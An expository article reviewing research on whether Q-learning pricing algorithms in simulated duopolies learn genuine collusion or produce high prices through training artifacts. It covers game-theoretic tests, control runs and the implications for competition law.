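# Telling genuine strategic behaviour from training artifacts in multi-agent learning

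## High prices in pricing simulations and the dispute over their cause

Multi-agent learning studies several learning programs in a shared environment, where each program's reward depends on what the others do. Pricing has become one of its most closely studied test cases. A researcher simulates a market with two firms, each with a learning algorithm that sets its price and is programmed to maximise that firm's profit, and runs the simulation for several hundred thousand rounds. The algorithms exchange no messages, and the code contains no instruction to cooperate, yet prices tend to settle well above the competitive level.

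Two explanations fit this result, and both would produce the same final prices. Each algorithm may have learned to answer a price cut with a price cut, which makes undercutting unprofitable, so neither firm does it. Alternatively, undercutting may be profitable, but training wound down before either algorithm had tried it often enough, under the right conditions, to learn that.

Most later work copies the experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The paper also gives a practical reason to care which explanation of high prices is right. Firms would soon drop an algorithm that grossly fails to optimise, so a competition authority should worry little about high prices caused by such a failure. It should worry more about high prices set by algorithms that are close to optimal, because firms would have good reason to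 keep using them.

### A market with two firms

The two firms sell similar but not identical products. In each period both choose a price at the same moment, customers respond, and each firm earns its margin times the quantity it sells. Both then see both prices, and the next period begins. The quantity follows a logit formula, a standard model of customers who pick one of several products or buy nothing:

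$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + 1}$$

Here $p_i$ is firm i's price, $a$ is the quality of the products, and $\mu$ measures how different the products seem to customers. The smaller $\mu$ is, the more readily customers switch to the cheaper product. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying from neither firm. Calvano and colleagues set $a = 2$, $\mu = 0.25$ and a cost of 1 per unit, so firm i earns $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$ each period.

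The one-shot Nash price in this market is 1.473. When both firms charge it, each earns 0.2229, and neither can raise its profit for the period by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price, 1.925, maximizes the two firms' joint profit and earns each firm 0.3375, which is 51 percent more than at the Nash price. Economists call any price above the one-shot Nash price supracompetitive.

In a market that opened for a single period, firms would not keep to the monopoly price of 1.925. By the demand formula, a firm whose rival charges that price does best by charging about 1.66, which earns it roughly 0.41 instead of 0.3375. When the market repeats, a firm that undercuts also has to face its rival's response in later periods. Later profits are weighted by the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, so profit one period ahead counts δ times as much as profit now, and profit two periods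 ahead counts δ² times as much. At δ = 0.95, the value in the main experiment, profit loses half its weight in about 14 periods.

Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price until one of them deviates, and the Nash price from then on. A firm that keeps to the monopoly price earns 0.3375 in every period, worth 0.3375/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that undercuts earns 0.41 once and 0.2229 in each later period. Keeping to the monopoly price is worth more whenever δ is above roughly 0.4, the threshold that Calvano and colleagues also give. A δ of 0.95 is far above that threshold, so the threat of Nash pricing is enough to deter undercutting.

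High prices can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, meaning that neither firm could do better by switching to a different pricing rule. It is also an equilibrium for both firms to charge the Nash price in every period, whatever happened before. The existence of a workable threat is no evidence that a learning algorithm will find it.

### Two prices and sixteen strategies

With the fifteen prices of the main experiment, the number of possible pairs of rules has 530 digits. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, therefore cut the menu to two prices, which leaves a game small enough to solve completely. A firm can charge the monopoly price, written C for "comply", or the Nash price, written D for "defect". The four possible profits carry the letters that game theorists use for the prisoner's dilemma:

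| | Rival charges 1.925 (C) | Rival charges 1.473 (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 1.925 (C)** | R = 0.3375 | S = 0.1180 |
| **Firm charges 1.473 (D)** | T = 0.3679 | P = 0.2229 |

In a single period, a firm earns more by choosing D than C whatever its rival chooses, but two firms that both choose D earn less than two that both choose C.

Each algorithm sets its price based only on its state, which is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous period. Its policy is the rule that gives its next price for each state. Each firm can charge C or D, so there are four states, and four letters describe a whole policy. They give the firm's next price after (C,C), (C,D), (D,C) and (D,D), in that order, with the firm's own price first in each pair. For example, CDCD repeats the rival's last price. There are sixteen (2⁴) possible policies, and three of them come up often in this literature.

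- **Always-defect (DDDD)** charges the low price in every state.
- **Grim trigger (CDDD)** charges the high price only after both firms did so, and the low price otherwise.
- **Win-stay-lose-shift (CDDC)** charges the high price after both firms chose the same price, and the low price after they chose different ones.

Grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift are conditional strategies, since the next price depends on what the rival did. Both also work as reward-punishment schemes, because they keep the price high while the rival does and make departures unprofitable. They differ in what happens after a departure. If one of two grim-trigger firms charges the low price once, even at random, both charge it from then on. Two win-stay-lose-shift firms return to the high price. If firm 1 undercuts, the firms have charged different prices, so both charge the low price in the next period. They have then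 charged the same price, so both go back to the high one. Firm 1 collects T, P and R instead of R three times. It gains 0.0304 in the first period and loses 0.1146 in the second, so undercutting is unprofitable at δ = 0.95 and would be profitable only for a firm with δ below about 0.27.

den Boer and colleagues worked through all 256 pairs of policies and asked which are mutual best replies in every state. The answer depends on δ and on how often the firms pick prices at random, but only three pairs ever qualify: both firms on always-defect, both on grim trigger, or both on win-stay-lose-shift.

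Two firms that both play CCCC set the high price no matter what. They charge the same prices and earn the same profits as two win-stay-lose-shift firms, but either could switch to the low price and earn T for ever, because the other would never react. The dispute over the simulations is largely about which of these pairs the trained algorithms resemble.

### How Q-learning sets a price

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. It keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every price. The entry Q(s, a) is a running estimate of the discounted profit from charging price a in state s and then, in every later period, charging the price with the highest estimate.

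1. The algorithm finds the row for the current state s.
2. With probability 1 − ε it charges the price with the highest entry in that row, the "greedy" choice. With probability ε it picks one of the prices at random.
3. It collects the period's profit π and observes the new state s′.
4. It revises the entry for the price it charged and leaves the rest of the table alone:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

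The learning rate α sets how much a single experience changes an estimate. Calvano and colleagues use α = 0.15 for most of their detailed results. They start each estimate at the discounted profit that the price would earn against a rival that sets prices at random.

The two-price game is small enough to work an update by hand. Against a random rival the high price earns 0.2278 per period on average, and dividing by 1 − δ = 0.05 gives a starting entry of 4.555. The low price earns 0.2954 on average, which gives 5.908. Suppose that both firms charged the high price last period and, through random choice, both do so again. The firm earns 0.3375 and finds itself in the same state, where the highest entry is 5.908. The bracket comes to 0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908 = 5.950, and the new entry for the high price is

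$$0.85 \times 4.555 + 0.15 \times 5.950 = 4.764.$$

The estimate has risen from 4.555 to 4.764, but the greedy choice in this state is still the low price, whose estimate is 5.908. If nothing else in the table changed, the high price would need 22 such coincidences to overtake it. Periods in which the firm charges the high price and the rival undercuts can't raise the estimate that far, because they move it towards 0.1180 + 0.95 × 5.908 = 5.731 and lower it once it is above that value. Den Boer and colleagues give this dependence on lucky joint exploration as one reason why the algorithms take so long to settle on high prices.

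Exploration fades as training goes on. In the standard set-up the probability of a random price in period t is

$$\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t},$$

which starts at 1 and falls towards zero at a speed set by β. With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the main value in the 2020 experiment, half of all choices are still random after about 173,000 periods and one in a hundred after about 1.15 million. Over a whole run, random choice alone takes the algorithm to each entry of its fifteen-price table about 20 times.

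While a rival chooses most of its prices at random, a firm cannot reliably reward or punish it, and always-defect is the only equilibrium of the two-price game. den Boer and colleagues calculated that, for δ = 0.95, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium once the exploration rate ε drops below 0.515, and win-stay-lose-shift once it drops below 0.292. In simulations with β = 10⁻⁴, ε reaches these thresholds at periods 6,633 and 12,308. Across 1,000 runs, pairs of grim-trigger policies began to spread at about the earlier period and pairs of win-stay-lose-shift policies at about the later one. An algorithm can therefore learn a threat only after its rival has become predictable enough to respond and before its own exploration has run out.

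A single Q-learning algorithm is proven to find the best policy if its environment stays the same and it keeps trying everything. The proof does not cover two algorithms that learn side by side, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. The table's entry for an undercut then reflects what undercutting earned when the algorithm tried it, against the rival as it behaved then. By the end of training the rival may behave quite differently, and the algorithm explores too little to correct the entry. The algorithm's design therefore cannot settle the question. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that one can check only after training whether the algorithms have arrived at stable and optimal behaviour.

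### The 2020 experiment and its headline numbers

In the full experiment, each firm chooses from 15 prices, running from 1.43 to 1.97 in steps of just under 0.04. This range extends slightly below the Nash price and slightly above the monopoly price. Two firms with 15 prices each make 225 states, so a table with a row for each state and a column for each price has 3,375 entries.

A session ends when both algorithms' greedy prices in all 225 states have stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods, or after a billion periods if that never happens. Nearly all sessions met this condition, after about 400,000 to several million periods. The condition tests only for stability. Calvano and colleagues note that sessions settle in practice only when experimentation is nearly over, and at that point a policy may stop changing because it is right or because the algorithm is getting no new information.

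They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β, and measured the outcome by the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm after the session has settled, $\pi^N$ the one-shot Nash profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. A Δ of 0 means Nash profits and a Δ of 1 means monopoly profits. The average Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the combinations, and 0.85 for the one studied in detail. Prices were almost always above the Nash price but rarely as high as the monopoly price.

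"Settled" covers several kinds of behaviour. In 28 percent of that detailed set of sessions, both firms ended on the same constant price, and in 37 percent they ended on different constant prices. The rest ended in a cycle, usually one that repeated every two periods.

Other researchers report prices where Calvano and colleagues report profits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the market, trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms and used the price index

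$$CI = \frac{\bar{p} - p^N}{p^M - p^N},$$

in which 0 is the Nash price and 1 the monopoly price. Their average was 0.668, a price of about 1.775. That looks a good deal lower than 85 percent, but the two numbers agree. Profit rises quickly as both prices leave the Nash level and flattens out towards the monopoly price, so two firms that steadily charged 1.775 would have a Δ of about 0.86. For the same reason a price exactly halfway between the landmarks gives a Δ of 0.70, as Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, point out. The names add to the confusion: Eschenbaum and Meylahn call the profit measure the "Collusion Index", while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use nearly the same name for the price measure. Anyone comparing results across papers should check which formula stands behind the number.

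Random pricing is also a fairer baseline than zero on these scales for judging what training added. The exact Nash price is not on the grid, and two firms that charge the nearest available price above it already have a Δ of about 12 percent. According to den Boer and colleagues, two firms that pick from the fifteen prices at random earn 0.2799 each on average, which gives a Δ of about 50 percent without any learning. The trained algorithms clearly do better, with a Δ of about 85 percent, which is 35 points above random pricing.

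Neither measure explains why prices are high. Two firms that both play CCCC score a perfect 1 on both measures, even though that strategy contains no threat.

### Who holds what

Calvano and colleagues hold that the algorithms learn to collude in the economist's sense. Their main evidence is that when they forced one algorithm to undercut for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both prices then rose back to their earlier level. They accept that high prices can also come from a failure to learn. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call the two cases genuine and spurious collusion. They trace the spurious kind mainly to a method of exploration that starts the table at unrealistically high values, so that the algorithm tries other prices when results fall short of those values. With random exploration, they argue, algorithms that remember the last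 period and put enough weight on future profit learn the genuine kind.

The spurious cases they had in mind came mostly from Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, which emphasises what an algorithm learns from each period. Asker and colleagues simulated two firms with identical products and algorithms that ignored future profit, so a threat of later punishment could not affect them. Algorithms that learned only from the price they had charged still settled on prices far above cost. Algorithms that also calculated what every other price would have earned quickly reached the Nash price. When future profit did count, even the better-informed algorithms priced above the Nash level, though by less than the others, and Asker and colleagues accept that something like a threat contributes in that case. They conclude that a significant part of the price rise in such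 simulations has nothing to do with punishment.

Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion about a different market, where algorithms controlling batteries buy and sell stored electricity. The algorithms quickly arrived at decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin showed that imperfect exploration could produce such decisions even if the algorithms were not very sophisticated.

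Den Boer and colleagues make the broadest criticism. In their two-price simulations, both firms ended up charging the high price about 75 percent of the time, but only about 43 percent of the runs ended with both firms on grim trigger or both on win-stay-lose-shift. A good part of the high pricing was therefore not supported by a collusive equilibrium. It is hard to say how far this result carries over to fifteen prices, because nobody can list the equilibria of the larger game.

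They also object that the high prices come too late to matter to the firms. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, everything a firm earns after period 165 adds less than a tenth of a percent to its discounted profit, and the algorithms need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. The final version of *Artificial Collusion*, published online in *Management Science* in June 2026, adds that both firms must commit to running the same algorithm with the same settings from the same moment, even though another pricing rule would earn more. It argues that this degree of coordination suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement first. The paper leaves open whether some other algorithm could collude on its own.

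Newer work has not settled the dispute. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the reaction to a forced price cut but still concluded that no working punishment scheme lay behind it. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained a more modern kind of algorithm, which sets prices on a continuous scale, in the same sort of market. It could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36 percent of the simulations, learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Where high prices had no such support, the gain from profitable deviations was typically a few hundredths of a percent. The same algorithm in the same market can evidently produce high prices with or without learned punishments to support them, so each trained pair has to be tested separately.

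## Choosing the claim to be tested

The statement "the agents learned to collude" bundles five claims, and a trained pair can meet some of them while failing others. In roughly rising order of strength:

1. Prices settle above the one-shot Nash level.
2. The agents' policies respond to what the rival charged before.
3. That response makes a named deviation unprofitable, such as undercutting for one period.
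4. Each policy is a best response to the other, so no deviation of any kind would pay.
5. The agents behave the same way with partners they have never met.

Calvano and colleagues based their case for collusion mainly on a forced price cut, which tests whether that particular deviation is profitable. Den Boer and colleagues counted equilibria instead. Because these methods test different claims, two teams can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether there was collusion.

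The two-price game has a pair of policies to illustrate each difference between one claim and the next. As before, the four letters of a policy give a firm's next price after (C,C), (C,D), (D,C) and (D,D), where the firm's own price is listed first.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | A pair that meets it but fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| Prices are supracompetitive | Compare settled prices with the Nash price and with random pricing | CCCC against CCCC |
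| Policies respond to the rival | Read the policies, or force a price change and watch the rival | CCCD against CCCD |
| A named deviation is unprofitable | Force that deviation and add up the discounted profits | CCDC against CDCC |
| Policies are mutual best responses | Compute the best reply to each frozen policy | Two grim-trigger firms |
| Behaviour carries to new partners | Rematch agents from separate runs | |

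Two firms that both play CCCC score Δ = 1 although, as den Boer and colleagues point out, the policy contains no reward or punishment. A firm that plays CCCD does take account of its rival, since it charges the low price only after both firms have done so. But it does not react when a rival undercuts its high price, so the rival can keep undercutting it indefinitely.

Den Boer and colleagues built the third pair to show that an unprofitable deviation does not imply an equilibrium. Firm 1 plays CCDC and firm 2 plays CDCC. If someone forces firm 1 to undercut once, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. This loses firm 1 money at any δ above 0.2653, and prices follow the same path as with two win-stay-lose-shift firms. But if someone forces firm 2 to undercut, firm 1 does not react, so firm 2 could charge the low price permanently and earn 0.3679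 per period instead of 0.3375. An evaluator who forced only firm 1 to deviate would pass this pair.

"Best response" also has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker one requires that neither firm could gain by changing its policy, given where prices have settled. The stronger one requires this from every state, including states that only a mistake would produce. Two firms that copy each other's last price (CDCD) meet the weaker standard at δ = 0.95 but not the stronger one. If firm 1 undercuts once, firm 2's policy is to undercut in return, and the firms then take turns undercutting each other. Firm 2 would average about 0.246 per period that way, with later profits discounted, compared with 0.3375 if it overlooked the first undercut.

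Policies that meet the stronger standard with their own partners can still fail with other partners. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price simulations, 41 percent of the runs ended with two win-stay-lose-shift firms and 2.4 percent with two grim-trigger firms. If a firm of one type is paired with a firm of the other, both keep charging the high price as long as they start there. But after a single low price from either firm, the grim-trigger firm charges the low price forever. The win-stay-lose-shift firm then alternates between the high and low prices and earns an average profit of 0.170 per period, less than the Nash profit.

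The order of the list is only rough. CCCC charges the high price with any partner, so a rematching test is informative only if the evaluator has said which behaviour should carry over. Courthoud (2021) reports another exception in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, where algorithms can learn reward-punishment schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions. What he calls self-punishment keeps high prices stable, so a deviation can be unprofitable even though neither policy responds to the rival.

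### What economists mean by collusion

Much of this literature starts from the economist Joseph Harrington's 2018 definition of collusion. Firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso connect such schemes to older results in repeated game theory, which define punishment more exactly.

In James Friedman's trigger strategies (1971), firms cooperate until anyone defects, then charge the one-shot Nash price forever. Grim trigger is the two-price version. Under the copying strategy above, a firm can lose more by punishing a defection than by ignoring it. Dilip Abreu's penal codes (1988) address this problem. A defection starts a punishment phase of calibrated severity, and any firm that fails to carry out its part restarts the phase. The threat is credible because each firm does better by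 carrying it out.

Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) studied firms that cannot observe each other directly. Such a firm can't tell a rival's secret cheating from an ordinary fall in demand, so a scheme that punishes cheating will sometimes set off a price war when nobody has cheated. An evaluator therefore cannot rule out a punishment scheme merely because punishment also follows innocent events. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso look for two other features. The scheme's response to departures from a prescribed path must make those departures unprofitable, and carrying out the response must itself be worthwhile.

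Den Boer and colleagues note that if collusion has to survive a stray low price, win-stay-lose-shift is the only strategy in their game that qualifies, which rules out grim trigger. They also complain that the 2020 experiment had no formal definition of a reward-punishment scheme. Without one, a reader could equally call the same fall and recovery of prices a price war or a return to Nash pricing, and nobody can count how many runs contain such a scheme.

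Many computer scientists use the word "collusion" more loosely. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, object that machine-learning papers often apply it to any price above the competitive benchmark. They hold that one has to judge collusion from the firms' policies, and that a policy must at least depend on past play to count as collusive. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, quote Harrington's definition but choose a broader one from Ibrahim Abada and co-authors, which covers any persistent supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. Two algorithms that had learned to play CCCC would be colluding under the broader definition but not under Harrington's.

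### Genuine, spurious and authentic collusion

Calvano and colleagues side with Harrington in counting high prices as genuine collusion only if the algorithms maintain them because they "anticipate retaliatory responses by rivals". This test is easiest to apply when the set-up rules out punishment. An algorithm with no memory cannot respond to a past undercut, and one that gives future profit almost no weight has no reason to avoid a later price war, so Calvano and colleagues count high prices in either case as spurious collusion. When the algorithms have memory and give real weight to future profit, high prices could be genuine or spurious collusion, and the evaluator has to test the policies to find out which.

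Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Chen Tang's 2024 survey sorts the debate into spurious, genuine and authentic collusion. The third label, they say, is Tang's name for a mathematical definition of algorithmic collusion that Arnoud den Boer proposed in 2023, so "authentic" is not necessarily just a stronger grade of "genuine".

According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Den Boer and colleagues object to describing algorithms in psychological terms. They hold that algorithms are neither tempted nor deterred, and that it is better to ask whether a policy is optimal. The way Q-learning works supports this view. The table entry for an undercut may be low because earlier undercuts led to price wars or because the agent hardly ever tried one. The agent chooses the same price in both cases, so its choice doesn't reveal the reason, but researchers can test whether undercutting would be profitable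 against the rival's policy.

Den Boer and colleagues are wary of the word "strategy". Defining a strategy as a table that maps last period's prices to a next price suits Q-learning with a one-period memory, but other pricing algorithms have no such table, and an algorithm's next price can depend on all the data it has collected. Two Q-learning policies can be best responses to each other even though a firm would earn more by running a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues therefore think that anyone who calls an algorithm collusive should show that it performs well against reasonable competitors, or explain why a firm would use it anyway.

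### Beliefs that nobody tests

A division into genuine and spurious leaves little room for a pair of agents that has learned correctly whether some deviations pay but not others. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that, for their trained pairs, undercutting for one period usually didn't pay but a better-planned deviation usually did. They call the deterrence incomplete, genuine for the first deviation and spurious for the second.

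They base their theory of such a pair on self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to what the other would actually do. In a self-confirming equilibrium, it need only be a best reply to what the player believes the other would do, and those beliefs can be wrong about situations that never arise, as long as they are right about the ones that do.

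In the two-price game, for example, suppose that two Q-learning firms have settled on CCCC. Each earns 0.3375 per period, so the table entry for the high price in state (C,C) approaches its true value of 0.3375/0.05 = 6.75. Suppose also that the entry for the low price still has its starting value of 5.908. Undercutting forever is actually worth 0.3679/0.05 = 7.358, but each firm keeps charging the high price because 6.75 is more than 5.908, and so it gets no evidence that 5.908 is too low. Even if a firm experimented, it would have to try the low price 21 times before that entry overtook the one for the high price, given a learning rate of 0.15 and a best entry of 6.75 in the state that follows an undercut.

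Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer self-confirming equilibrium as an interpretation but have not proved that their agents reach one. The interpretation also doesn't establish whether a threat exists. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, including one that rests on a real threat, because the agents' beliefs about deviations they don't try may be correct. To find out whether those beliefs are correct, someone has to make the deviation that the agents no longer make.

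### High prices without threats

Calvano and colleagues (2020) distinguished prices supported by a reward-punishment scheme from prices that "result from a failure to optimize". In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved that there are other possibilities.

Their simplest market has two sellers without costs and one buyer, who buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1. Competition would push the price close to zero. The first seller commits to a learning algorithm with no regret. Regret compares what the seller earned with what the best single price would have earned:

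$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \max_p \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\pi_t(p) - \pi_t(p_t)\right]$$

Here $p_t$ is the price the seller charged in period t, and $\pi_t(p)$ is what it would have earned at price p with the rival's price unchanged. "No regret" means average regret per period shrinks towards zero, a common standard for a good learning algorithm. The second seller then picks any pricing rule that earns it at least as much as random pricing would. It may even draw every price from one fixed distribution and ignore what the first seller does. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that both sellers then earn a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue.

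For example, suppose the second seller draws its prices at random so that the chance of a price above x is 1/(ex), for any x between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1. A first seller that charges x makes the sale with that probability, so it earns x × 1/(ex) = 1/e on average, whichever x it picks. A slight adjustment to the distribution can make a price just below 1 its best choice, and a no-regret algorithm will learn to charge that price. The second seller then has the lower price about 63 percent of the time and also earns roughly 1/e. Together they collect 2/e, or about 74 percent of the monopoly revenue, even though the second seller never responds to anything. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report numerical evidence that the fraction is no smaller than this.

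They also found a Nash equilibrium of this type in the choice of algorithms. It requires the first seller to meet a stricter standard, no swap regret (also called calibrated regret), which means that the seller could not have gained by replacing any one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. If the second seller draws its prices from a certain fixed distribution, neither seller can gain by deploying a different algorithm. The first seller would lower its price if its rival steadily undercut it, but it would do so because a lower price had become its best reply, not because it had a rule for punishing the rival.

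In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026), the computer scientist Jason Hartline accepts the original paper's result but rejects the word "collusion" in its title. He argues that collusion requires both parties to be complicit, and here only the second seller behaves non-competitively, while the learner does what any competent pricing algorithm would do. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes an audit that would catch the second seller, because two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while they post supracompetitive prices. In the worked case, the second seller earns 0.37 per period against a learner that charges nearly 1. It would have earned almost 1 by slightly undercutting that price in every period, so its regret is about 0.63 per period. However, this calculation holds the learner's prices fixed. In the actual market,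 the learner would soon have begun to undercut in turn, so the second seller can have high regret and still be choosing well in the repeated game.

Both sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about the word "collusion". The mathematics matters more to an evaluator because it shows that the absence of a threat does not prove that either algorithm failed to optimise. Other models produce similar prices in other ways. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), two firms that care only about current profit independently choose and update their pricing algorithms, and prices repeatedly rise to collusive levels. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that two Q-learning policies without punishment can hold a high price permanently, and warns that tests which look for punishment can miss such cases.

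### Harm and remedy

Buyers in the two-price market pay 1.925 whether the sellers play CCCC or win-stay-lose-shift. Abada and co-authors, quoted by Bichler and colleagues, conclude that harm "comes from supra-competitive prices, not the policy functions that produce those prices". Someone estimating buyers' losses needs to test only the first claim on the list.

A competition authority that wants to bring prices down needs to know more. If the algorithms use threats, the authority could try to prohibit pricing rules that punish a rival's price cuts. A common suggestion is to check whether an algorithm takes competitors' past prices as an input, but Courthoud's self-punishing algorithms would pass that check. A prohibition on threats would also not affect the sellers in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market. Hartline would regulate both sellers who manipulate a market and those who naively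 fail to optimise, and he concedes that a regulator may struggle to tell them apart.

If high prices depend on two particular algorithms having trained together, the authority could disrupt the pairing, for example by encouraging entry or requiring firms to retrain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that frozen policies lose most of their coordination when paired with a new partner. They add that algorithms that keep learning can rebuild it over tens of thousands of periods, so the effect of a single disruption might not last.

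The mechanism may also matter for legal liability. As *Learning to Charge More* explains, firms that coordinate without communicating generally act lawfully, and the algorithmic pricing cases in US courts have so far involved something closer to an agreement. Many legal scholars see a gap in the law here, but Sethi (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that the assumptions that justify tolerating tacit collusion between human managers do not hold for algorithms, and that existing antitrust law can cover collusion by algorithms.

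## How learning alone can raise prices, and the control runs that show it

A control run repeats the training with one ingredient changed. If prices stay high after a researcher removes everything a threat would need, a threat can't be the reason for them. If prices collapse when only the starting values are changed, those values were part of the cause. Runs like these have uncovered several ways in which learning alone raises prices. Most of them begin with the fact that standard Q-learning updates its estimate of a price's value only when it charges that price.

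### Starting values that are too high

Asker and colleagues built a simple example in which two firms sell identical products that cost 2 per unit to make. Customers buy from the cheaper firm at any price up to 10, and firms that charge the same price split the sales. There are 100 possible prices, and the Nash prices are 2.03 and 2.13. The pricing algorithms have no memory and put no weight on future profit, so each keeps just one estimate per price of what that price earns. Each algorithm always charges the price with the highest estimate and never picks one at random.

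The algorithms explore anyway because of their starting estimates, which Asker and colleagues drew at random between 10 and 20. No price can earn more than 8, so a price's estimate falls the first time an algorithm tries it. With a learning rate of 0.1, each try moves that estimate a tenth of the way toward the profit earned and leaves the other 99 estimates unchanged. Soon another price has the highest estimate, and the algorithm switches to it. This method of exploring, called optimistic initialization, is slow. If a price's estimate starts at 15 and the price never makes a sale, the algorithm must try it 15 times before the estimate falls below 3.2.

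The process stops when both firms happen to charge the same price and the profit each earns from splitting the market is higher than every other estimate in either table. In one run that Asker and colleagues traced, this happened in period 1,645 at a price of 8.89, after the firms had already matched prices 22 times without getting stuck. At 8.89 each firm earns about 3.4. A firm that charged one step less would win the whole market and earn about 6.8, but its estimate for that price had fallen below 3.4 in earlier periods, when the rival was not charging 8.89. The algorithm never charges the lower price again, so it never corrects the estimate.

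The process tends to stop at a high price because the estimates start high and fall. They reach 4, which each firm earns when both charge 10, long before they reach 0.07, which each earns when both charge 2.13. Across 100 runs, the lowest final price was 5.06 and the median was 8.34.

A researcher can expose this artifact by starting the table at neutral values and letting the algorithm explore at random instead. Calvano and colleagues did this in 2023 in a similar market, with a cost of 1, a monopoly price of 2 and 15 possible prices. Algorithms without memory that started from optimistic values settled on prices well above cost. Those that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, and never more than one step higher. When Calvano and colleagues mixed the two methods, prices moved closer to cost as the share of random exploration grew.

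### Exploration that ends too soon

Neutral starting values do not help if the algorithm stops exploring before it has learned what undercutting earns. *Learning to Charge More* states exactly when a price gets locked in. Write $p^C$ for a high price, $\pi(p^C)$ for a firm's profit when both charge it, and $Q(p^C, p)$ for the estimate of charging $p$ after both have charged $p^C$. When exploration ends, two things must hold for each firm. The high price must have the highest estimate, both after joint high pricing and after whatever prices the firms charged last. And for every other price $p$,

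$$Q(p^C, p) \le \frac{\pi(p^C)}{1-\delta},$$

so that no estimate of a deviation exceeds the value of charging the high price forever. From then on both firms charge $p^C$ in every period. The conditions concern only what the table contains and don't require undercutting to be unprofitable. The two firms that both played CCCC in the earlier example meet them, even though undercutting would have paid.

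Even a table that starts with all zeros can end up this way. If both firms pick the high price in every exploratory period, their estimates for undercutting are still zero when exploration stops. *Learning to Charge More* proves that this has a positive probability, but with two firms and 15 prices, its lower bound on that probability is below 1 in 50,000. The proof therefore shows that lock-in is possible, but not that it is common. It also works for the competitive price, so lock-in alone doesn't explain why simulated prices are so often high.

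Abada and Lambin blamed imperfect exploration for the seeming collusion of their battery algorithms, so an obvious control is to make the algorithms explore more. But how exploration ends can matter as much as the amount of exploration. Asker and colleagues kept their optimistic start, added random experiments for 10,000 periods, and then switched the experiments off. The median price was 8.03 with the fewest experiments. With the most, when the algorithms had tried every price at least 48 times, it was still 4.15, about twice the Nash price. Asker and colleagues concluded that experimentation is not a simple fix.

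The starting values can't account for much of that 4.15, because after 48 revisions at a learning rate of 0.1, less than 1 percent of a starting value remains in the estimate. The sudden end of exploration is a more likely cause. In the runs with the most experiments, each firm was still choosing its price at random 40 percent of the time when exploration ended. Against such a rival, a price of 6 earns about 0.64 per period from the rival's random prices alone, whereas the Nash price can never earn more than 0.13. The algorithms had learned to price against a rival that often chose at random, and then the random choices stopped. A control run should therefore reduce exploration gradually.

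It should also record how often each algorithm tried undercutting late in training, when its rival's behaviour was close to its final form. The count helps to show whether a low estimated value for undercutting reflects a learned punishment or too few recent trials.

The method of exploration also matters. Under softmax (Boltzmann) exploration, the chance of picking a price shrinks exponentially as its estimated value falls behind the best one. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, note that this makes a high price especially hard to escape, because the algorithm almost never retries an undercut with a low estimate. Calvano and colleagues trace the high prices in a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak to softmax exploration that decreased too fast.

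### Learning only from the price charged

In the run that stuck at 8.89, each firm could have worked out from its rival's price what a slightly lower price would have earned. Asker and colleagues call an algorithm asynchronous if it updates only the estimate for the price it charged, and synchronous if it updates the estimates for all prices. Their synchronous algorithm applies the following rule to every price $p$, where $p_j$ is the price the rival has just charged:

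$$W(p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,W(p) + \alpha\,\pi(p, p_j)$$

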